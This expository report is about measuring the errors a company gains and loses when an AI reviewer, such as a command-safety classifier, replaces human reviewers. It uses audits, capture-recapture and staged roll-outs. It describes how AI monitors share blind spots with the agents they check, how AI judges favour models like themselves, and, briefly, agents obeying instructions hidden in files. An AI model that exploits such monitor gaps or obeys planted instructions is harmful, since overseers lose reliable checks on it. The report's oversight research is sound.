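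The benefit is so small because, in the formula, the correlation affects only the part of the overlap that exceeds chance, which was about half of the total in these experiments. Lower miss rates reduce both that part and the overlap expected by chance. If two checkers each miss 20 percent with a correlation of 0.36, their joint miss rate is 9.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the joint rate to 8.2 percent, but so does keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each checker's miss rate to about 17 percent. If the partner from another family misses 25 percent instead of 20, the joint rate is 9.5 percent even with the lower correlation, so most of the advantage is lost.

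A comparison between the probes and the models' own yes-or-no answers supports the same conclusion. When both were set to accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3 percent for the answers and 9.1 percent for mass-mean probes. The probes' errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the answers). Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, which lowered the product p1 × p2 from 9.3 to 5.4 percent.

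Diversity is still worth having when it doesn't reduce accuracy, but choosing different brands is an unreliable way to get it. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a company would learn much more from testing the two models it plans to use. The claims in these tests came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

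Measuring how often checkers share errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, one statement puts 61 below 72 and the other puts it above. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, and this can be counted without knowing which statement is false. The count is only a minimum, because when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth.

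### The overlap between testers and classifier

The Claude Code study measures the errors that people and an AI share, because human testers and an AI classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers missed 910 (86.4 percent) and the classifier missed 116 (11.0 percent). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 / 1,053). They actually shared 110 misses, which gives a correlation of about 0.09.

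With these miss rates, the correlation could not have been higher than 0.14, so 0.09 is further from independence than it seems. The testers missed so much that many of their misses would have overlapped even if the misses were independent. The 110 shared misses are about three-fifths of the way from the number expected under independence to the maximum possible, 116. Under independence, an excess this large would occur less than one time in a hundred.

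If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they stopped only 6. They stopped 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were probably hard for people too. This overlap partly explains the small number of new misses in Anthropic's study.

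### When an AI checks a similar AI

The calculation changes if the person is the second check behind an AI. Suppose an AI filter misses 20 percent of harmful commands, and a company is choosing who should review what the filter passes. The correlations below are assumptions that roughly match those measured between people and the classifier and between language models.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation with the filter | Missed by both |
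|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly attentive person | 40% | 0.1 | 10.0% |
| AI similar to the filter | 30% | 0.4 | 13.3% |
| Person as inattentive as the testers | 86% | 0.1 | 18.6% |

On its own, the second AI would miss a quarter fewer harmful commands than the attentive person. But if it replaces the person behind the filter, a third more harmful commands get through, because it tends to miss the ones the filter has already missed. The person's errors are more independent of the filter's, but that doesn't help if the person hardly looks at the commands. In this example, the person is the better choice only if they miss fewer than about 57 percent of harmful commands, and the testers missed far more.

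Kohli offers some evidence that people's errors are less alike than models' errors. By the same formula, a panel of ten people was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison is biased towards people, because the right answer was whatever most human annotators chose, so a misconception that most people share would have counted as correct.

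Better evidence comes from tests in which one model grades another's work without an answer key. A judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better (51 percent to 41) when the same questions were multiple-choice. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

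An AI that reviews an agent's commands could share the agent's errors. An agent will often not issue a command that it recognises as destructive, so most of the dangerous commands that reach the reviewer are ones the agent misjudged. A reviewer running on a similar model may misjudge them for the same reason. If it runs on the same model, the two may share a fault completely, as Waymo's cars did at construction zones. The Claude Code study could not measure such shared errors, because the agent had not proposed the dangerous commands itself, so the classifier's miss rate for the agent's own mistakes may be higher than the 11 percent measured.

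## How to estimate the failures that remain and the failures that are new

An experiment on one company's reviewers is an imperfect guide for another company, whose agents make different mistakes and whose staff may be more or less attentive. A company considering a replacement can measure most of what it needs for itself, in this order:

1. Name the new reviewer and what it replaces.
2. Define the harm and grade its severity.
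3. Measure the hazard flow before and after the change.
4. Run both reviewers on the same cases.
5. Count the removed, shared and new misses.
6. Reweight the counts to match the real mix of cases.
7. Follow outcomes after deployment.
8. Report the net change in harm with its uncertainty.

### The replacement and the harm

A description of the new reviewer should cover its software version, what it can read, how much checking it may do and what happens to the cases it blocks. The description of the old arrangement should be equally honest, even if that arrangement amounts to approving everything.

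The definition of harm can affect the result more than the choice of reviewer does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which one automated judge looked for invented content in the same 100 clinical notes under two criteria. The rate was 35.2 percent under the first and 9.1 percent under the second. A company that used the first criterion before a change and the second after it would report a 74 percent improvement even if the notes were no better.

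Failures also need to be scored for severity. Anthropic graded the harm in its flagged sessions from 0, for fully reversible harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for harm like leaking a company's entire source code. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer removed 15 of a human's 20 misses and added 7 new ones, which cut the number of misses by 40 percent. If each new miss does three times as much damage as an old one, total harm still rises by 30 percent.

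### Measuring the hazard flow

The hazard flow includes harmful cases that the reviewer passed, and nobody has a list of those. Checking only the flagged cases will reveal false alarms but no misses. To find the misses, someone has to audit a random sample of the passed cases.

Suppose a reviewer sees 10,000 commands in a month and blocks 100, of which 80 turn out to be harmful. Auditors examine a random tenth of the 9,900 passed commands and find 2 harmful ones. This suggests about 20 misses among all the passed commands, so the hazard flow is about 100 and the miss rate about 20 percent. Small audits are much better than none, but their estimates are imprecise. Finding 2 harmful commands in 990 is compatible with about 2 to 72 misses among all the passed commands, and so with a miss rate between 3 and 47 percent.

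Several AI reviewers can miss the same failure, so their agreement can't replace an audit. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four AI systems search American companies' annual reports for numerical limits set by lenders, such as a maximum leverage ratio. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full. Of the 220 sampled reports in which all four systems had found nothing, 16 contained a limit. That is 7 percent, but Gun had sampled some groups of reports more heavily than others. After weighting to correct for this, the estimate for all such reports is about 5 percent. All four systems missed the limit in an estimated one in eight of the reports that had one.

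All 16 omissions came from rules that the systems shared, such as the rules for which passages they received. A company that audited only the cases on which its AI reviewers disagreed would have missed all 16.

Auditors make mistakes too. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), two people independently labelled 80 rounds of an AI agent's work without seeing the automated judge's scores. They agreed on 90 percent, but chance alone would have produced 74 percent agreement. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends auditing the old and new workflows without telling auditors which one produced each case. If auditors overlook half the misses in both, they will count 10 and 6 instead of 20 and 12, and the proportional gain will still be 40 percent. If they are better at spotting the kinds of misses people make, the comparison will favour the AI.

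### A model that holds the hazard flow constant

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a Bayesian framework for forecasting harm at different levels of automation:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × average severity

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, and P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. Multiplying P(F) by the number of decisions gives the hazard flow. P(H | F, A) combines the miss rate with the chance that later safeguards fail.

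In their example, a lender makes 1,000 credit decisions a month, 3 percent of them involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85 percent of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. With human review, 15 percent cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month.

In this example, automation makes the loss much larger, the opposite of what the human-error argument implies. But Srivastava and Sah chose the 85 and 15 percent figures for illustration. If the lender's reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of failures, as the testers in the Claude Code study did, the loss with human review would be $1.296 million, slightly more than without it.

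The framework also assumes that automation leaves P(F) unchanged. Srivastava and Sah say this may not hold, because a highly automated system may receive more testing, which lowers P(F), or handle more decisions and meet more unusual cases, which raises it. If P(F) rose from 3 to 4 percent, the automated lender would lose $1.7 million a month. More decisions would increase the total loss even if P(F) stayed the same.

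Their other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. From the size of the loss and an assumed maximum exposure, they infer a 98 percent chance of failure per software deployment. But one failed deployment can't show how often deployments fail. The share of failures attributed to human error has the same weakness, because it counts only failures. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that a proper test of the framework would need the total number of deployments and records of near misses, or failures that someone caught in time.

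### Seeded cases

Once both reviewers have judged the same cases, the numbers of removed and new misses determine the replacement gain and show whether it could be luck. The exact McNemar test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of these misses were equally likely to be removed or new. For 15 removed and 7 new misses, the probability is 13 percent, so the 40 percent gain in the example might be due to chance. A company would need to test more than 100 harmful commands to be confident that the gain is real.

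The easiest way to obtain harmful cases is to plant them. Planted cases have a known answer, so researchers can count every miss, including the shared ones. Lijo did this in October 2026 with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Some briefs had one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or from another company. Lijo varied how many lines of the original statements the reviewer could look up.

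| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (every line) | 100% |

The same AI reviewer can therefore have almost any catch rate on the same kind of error, depending on how much checking it does. A test with nine lookups would be a poor guide to the catch rate in a deployment that allows only one lookup to save money.

The reviewer's expectations mattered too. In another part of the experiment, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer could check as much as it liked. When Lijo told it the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Seeding can distort people's performance similarly, because people often overlook rare things. A test in which one case in five is harmful may make them look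 better than they are at work, where one case in a thousand is harmful.

Lijo warns that seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured the difference using 42 hardware designs written in code. Twelve AI models reviewed each design once with a real bug, introduced by an AI code generator, and once with a seeded bug, made by changing a single operator. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 seeded ones. Mahmud suggests that the seeded bugs stand out, while the real ones sit in code generated to look right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise found that AI systems for reviewing scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on seeded contradictions.

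This bias may not cancel out when two reviewers face the same seeded cases. Suppose an AI misses 2 percent of seeded cases and 6 percent of real ones, roughly Mahmud's ratio, while a person misses 20 percent of both. Replacing the person with the AI would then cut misses by 90 percent on the seeded cases but by only 70 percent on the real ones.

The kind of error planted also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which researchers inserted some items into an answer key and removed others. AI models caught the insertions six to seven times as often as the removals. A test set made only of insertions would hide the models' weakness at catching omissions.

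Even known answers need checking. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

A test should also include harmless cases. On the 114 designs that remained, the twelve models missed 59 bugs but rejected correct code 325 times. Some of their successes were also lucky. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 percent of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41 percent.

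### Capture-recapture

With real cases, nobody knows how many harmful ones both reviewers let through. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and solve it by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied the method to defects found by different inspectors since 1992. If two readers both find a harmful cases, the first alone finds b, and the second alone finds c, then

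missed by both = b × c / a

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

Suppose a person finds 40 harmful commands, an AI finds 60, and 30 of these are the same. The AI found three-quarters of the commands that the person found. If it also found three-quarters of all harmful commands, there are 80 in total. The two readers found 70 between them, so they both missed 10, which the formula also gives (10 × 30 / 30 = 10). Chapman's version of the estimate, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to reduce bias in small samples, gives a 95 percent interval of 70 to 89 for the total, so both readers would have missed between 0 and 19 commands.

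The calculation assumes that the two readers' misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same cases, they also tend to find the same ones, which inflates a and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the example actually contained 100 harmful commands, so that both readers missed the same 30. By the correlation formula given earlier, their misses would have a correlation of only 0.25, yet the estimate of 10 would be a third of the true number.

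We can check capture-recapture against the Claude Code study, where we know that both the testers and the classifier missed 110 commands. The method would estimate that number at 6 × 800 / 137, or about 35, with an interval of roughly 4 to 65, based on the commands that at least one of them stopped.

A capture-recapture estimate can be wrong with nothing in the estimate to show it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the method to count the actions of AI agents that were missing from incomplete logs, in experiments where the true count was known. Under good conditions, the 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that were also hard to see by other means, the interval contained the true count only 19 percent of the time, yet the intervals were barely wider.

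A third source can help if it fails for different reasons. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because you can't tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. Theodoro's good result relied on a record of what the agents' work had changed by the end. With only the two logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. A company with a human and an AI reviewer might use a record of restored backups as its third source.

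False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compared a text search with a complete index of a computer-checked proof. About 18 percent of the search's matches were false, and the estimate was 22 percent too high. The readers' findings therefore need confirmation before being counted. If the findings are confirmed but the readers make similar mistakes, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, and a random audit of the cases both readers passed is more trustworthy.

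### Reweighting to the real mix of cases

A reviewer's overall miss rate is an average over different kinds of case, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5 percent of harmful commands whose danger is obvious from the text and 40 percent of those whose danger depends on what the user agreed to, while a human reviewer misses 20 percent of each kind.

| Share of harmful commands that depend on the user's intent | AI miss rate | Human miss rate | Replacement gain |
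|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 20% | 57.5% |
| 43% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 29.5% | 20% | −47.5% |

A vendor whose test set matches the top row can truthfully report a gain of more than half to a customer whose harm will rise by almost half. To avoid this, the customer should measure the miss rate for each kind of harmful case, multiply each rate by that kind's share of its own harmful cases, and add the results.

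The weights must be shares of harmful cases, which may be very different from shares of all cases. If a tenth of commands depend on the user's intent, but those commands are ten times as likely to be harmful as the others, they make up 53 percent of the harmful ones, and the AI's miss rate is 23 percent.

Large differences between kinds of error are realistic. Across the tests with one to nine lookups, Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89 percent of the figures taken from another company but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds. (A figure from another company appears twice in the brief, which may give it away.)

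Reweighting can also let a few cases heavily influence the estimate. If the 40 percent comes from 4 misses in 10 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. A company should therefore make difficult cases a much larger share of its tests than of its work, and use the weights to correct for the difference.

### A simulation of benefit payments

Before testing any AI, a company or government can simulate how the result would depend on the AI's abilities. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) does this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main American food benefit. States whose payment errors reach 6 percent of benefits will soon have to pay part of the cost. In some states, experienced staff check applications before the state pays, and Chohlas-Wood simulated using AI to direct those checks.

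The simulation used a random sample of real cases that state auditors had investigated intensively, so the mix of errors did not depend on what an earlier reviewer had caught. The AI's performance was an assumption. In the main version, the AI flagged 80 percent of the errors visible in the case file, and staff corrected 80 percent of those. The AI never flagged errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant did not mention.

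Chohlas-Wood compared using AI flags alone with a combined approach, in which staff also searched cases the AI had not flagged. Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6 percent, and the table shows how many of them each approach brought below that level.

| Assumption about the AI | AI flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| Flags 80% (main version) | 19 | 26 |
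| Flags 100% | 21 | 27 |
| Flags 80%, but can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| Flags 80%, and can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

Raising detection from 80 percent to 100 percent helped only two more jurisdictions when staff relied on AI flags alone. Widening the kinds of error the AI could detect helped eight more. An agency should therefore consider giving the AI more information, such as wage records, before paying for a model that reads the existing file more accurately.

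The combined approach depended much less on how good the AI was, because people could still find errors that the AI couldn't detect. Ordinary review guided by a statistical risk score, without AI, also brought 25 jurisdictions below the threshold, but at a median of about seven times the cost of the combined approach. These results support testing the combination, though they can't show that a real AI would flag 80 percent of errors. Chohlas-Wood suggests comparing AI flags with human assessments first and then running pilots.

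### Rare failures

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for q gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1 percent. To show that it is below one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

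Lijo, for example, had planned to test the reviewer on natural errors too, but the AI that wrote the drafts made none in 140 briefs. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/140, or 2.1 percent, for that AI's error rate. Lijo notes that this limit is optimistic, because the 140 briefs drew on only 20 sets of filings and so were not fully independent.

When there are a few failures, an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval serves the same purpose. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the observed number or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which the observed number or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For the 6 new misses among 1,053 dangerous commands in the Claude Code study, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent.

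The low figure partly reflects how few commands the testers stopped, since a miss counts as new only if the person would have stopped the command. The 6 new misses are 4.2 percent of the 143 commands that the testers stopped, with an interval of about 1.6 to 8.9 percent. The 4.2 percent figure is more relevant to a company with attentive reviewers, because they stop far more than 143 in 1,053.

The interval for the study's overall gain of 87 percent is narrower, roughly 85 to 89 percent. All these intervals reflect only chance, not differences between planted and real commands.

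### New kinds of failure

A test set built from past human errors can show whether an AI reviewer repeats them, but it can't contain errors no human reviewer has made, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a file or approving everything after a software update. To find these new errors, people have to read complete records of the new system's work, including cases that seemed to go well, without a fixed list of things to look for.

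*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fixed list of failure categories can conceal a common failure. The study examined failed runs by teams of AI agents, for which earlier researchers had recorded the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. In a pilot, an AI model read 20 runs in full and reported 14 points where the study's own categories did not fit. One of these led to a search of all the records, which found that in 26 of 58 runs in one set, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The earlier researchers had no category for this and had mostly recorded some other agent as responsible.

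Incident reports can also suggest how many kinds of failure are still unseen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply a formula that I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of reports

If a company has 200 incident reports and 12 kinds of failure appear only once, there is about a 6 percent chance that the next report will describe a new kind of failure. When many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

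The result is conservative only on average, though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3 percent and the mean true value was 27.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 47 percent of samples. The formula also needs a separate entry for every occurrence, so a list with one entry per known bug won't work. It doesn't measure severity or account for failures that nobody notices, and old reports are a poor guide after a major software update.

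### Following the change in practice

In shadow running, the AI reviewer judges real cases as they arrive, but the human's decision takes effect. A company can count removed and new misses on its actual work without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes. It still needs an audit to find the misses that the human and the AI share. If the human sees the AI's verdict, the two judgments are no longer independent. Shadow running changes nothing for the agents or the staff, so it cannot detect whether automating review would increase the flow of hazards or lead staff to neglect backups.

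In a staged roll-out, the AI reviewer takes control for some teams first, and the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. If incidents per 1,000 tasks fall from 10 to 6 in the first teams and from 10 to 9 in the others, the AI reviewer probably accounts for a fall of 3, not 4. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. When Anthropic changed the default for individuals and teams, large business customers could still choose. Comparing those groups would mix the effect of the classifier with existing differences between the customers.

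Choosing at random which teams switch removes that problem and is the best way to measure the net change in harm, but rare harms require very large trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 6 incidents per 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 78,000 tasks in each group, even if every task were independent. Tasks within a team usually aren't. In Lijo's simulation of a study with 16 workers, 95 percent intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88 percent of the time.

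| What the company wants to detect | Shadow running | Staged roll-out | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed and new misses | Yes | Only with extra human review | Only with extra human review |
| Change in the hazard flow | No | Yes, if the groups are comparable | Yes |
| Weaker later safeguards | No | Yes, if it lasts long enough | Yes, if it lasts long enough |
| Net change in harm | No | Yes, if the groups are comparable | Yes |

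The methods work best in sequence. Shadow running can rule out a bad AI reviewer with little effort. A company that has to introduce the AI in stages anyway can then randomize the order in which teams get it. After the switch, people can keep reviewing a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's verdict. This reveals new misses as they arise and gives staff some of the practice they would need if the AI broke down.

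### What a credible claim should report

- The miss rate and false-alarm rate of both reviewers on the same cases, with the number of cases and where they came from.
- The number of removed, shared and new misses, and the severity of each group.
- The miss rate for each kind of case, and each kind's share of the harmful cases in real use.
- The hazard flow before and after the change, in total and per task.
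- The size of the random audit of passed cases, and the number of misses it found.
- The number of incidents that fitted no existing category.
- The net change in total harm, with a 95 percent interval and the length of the follow-up.
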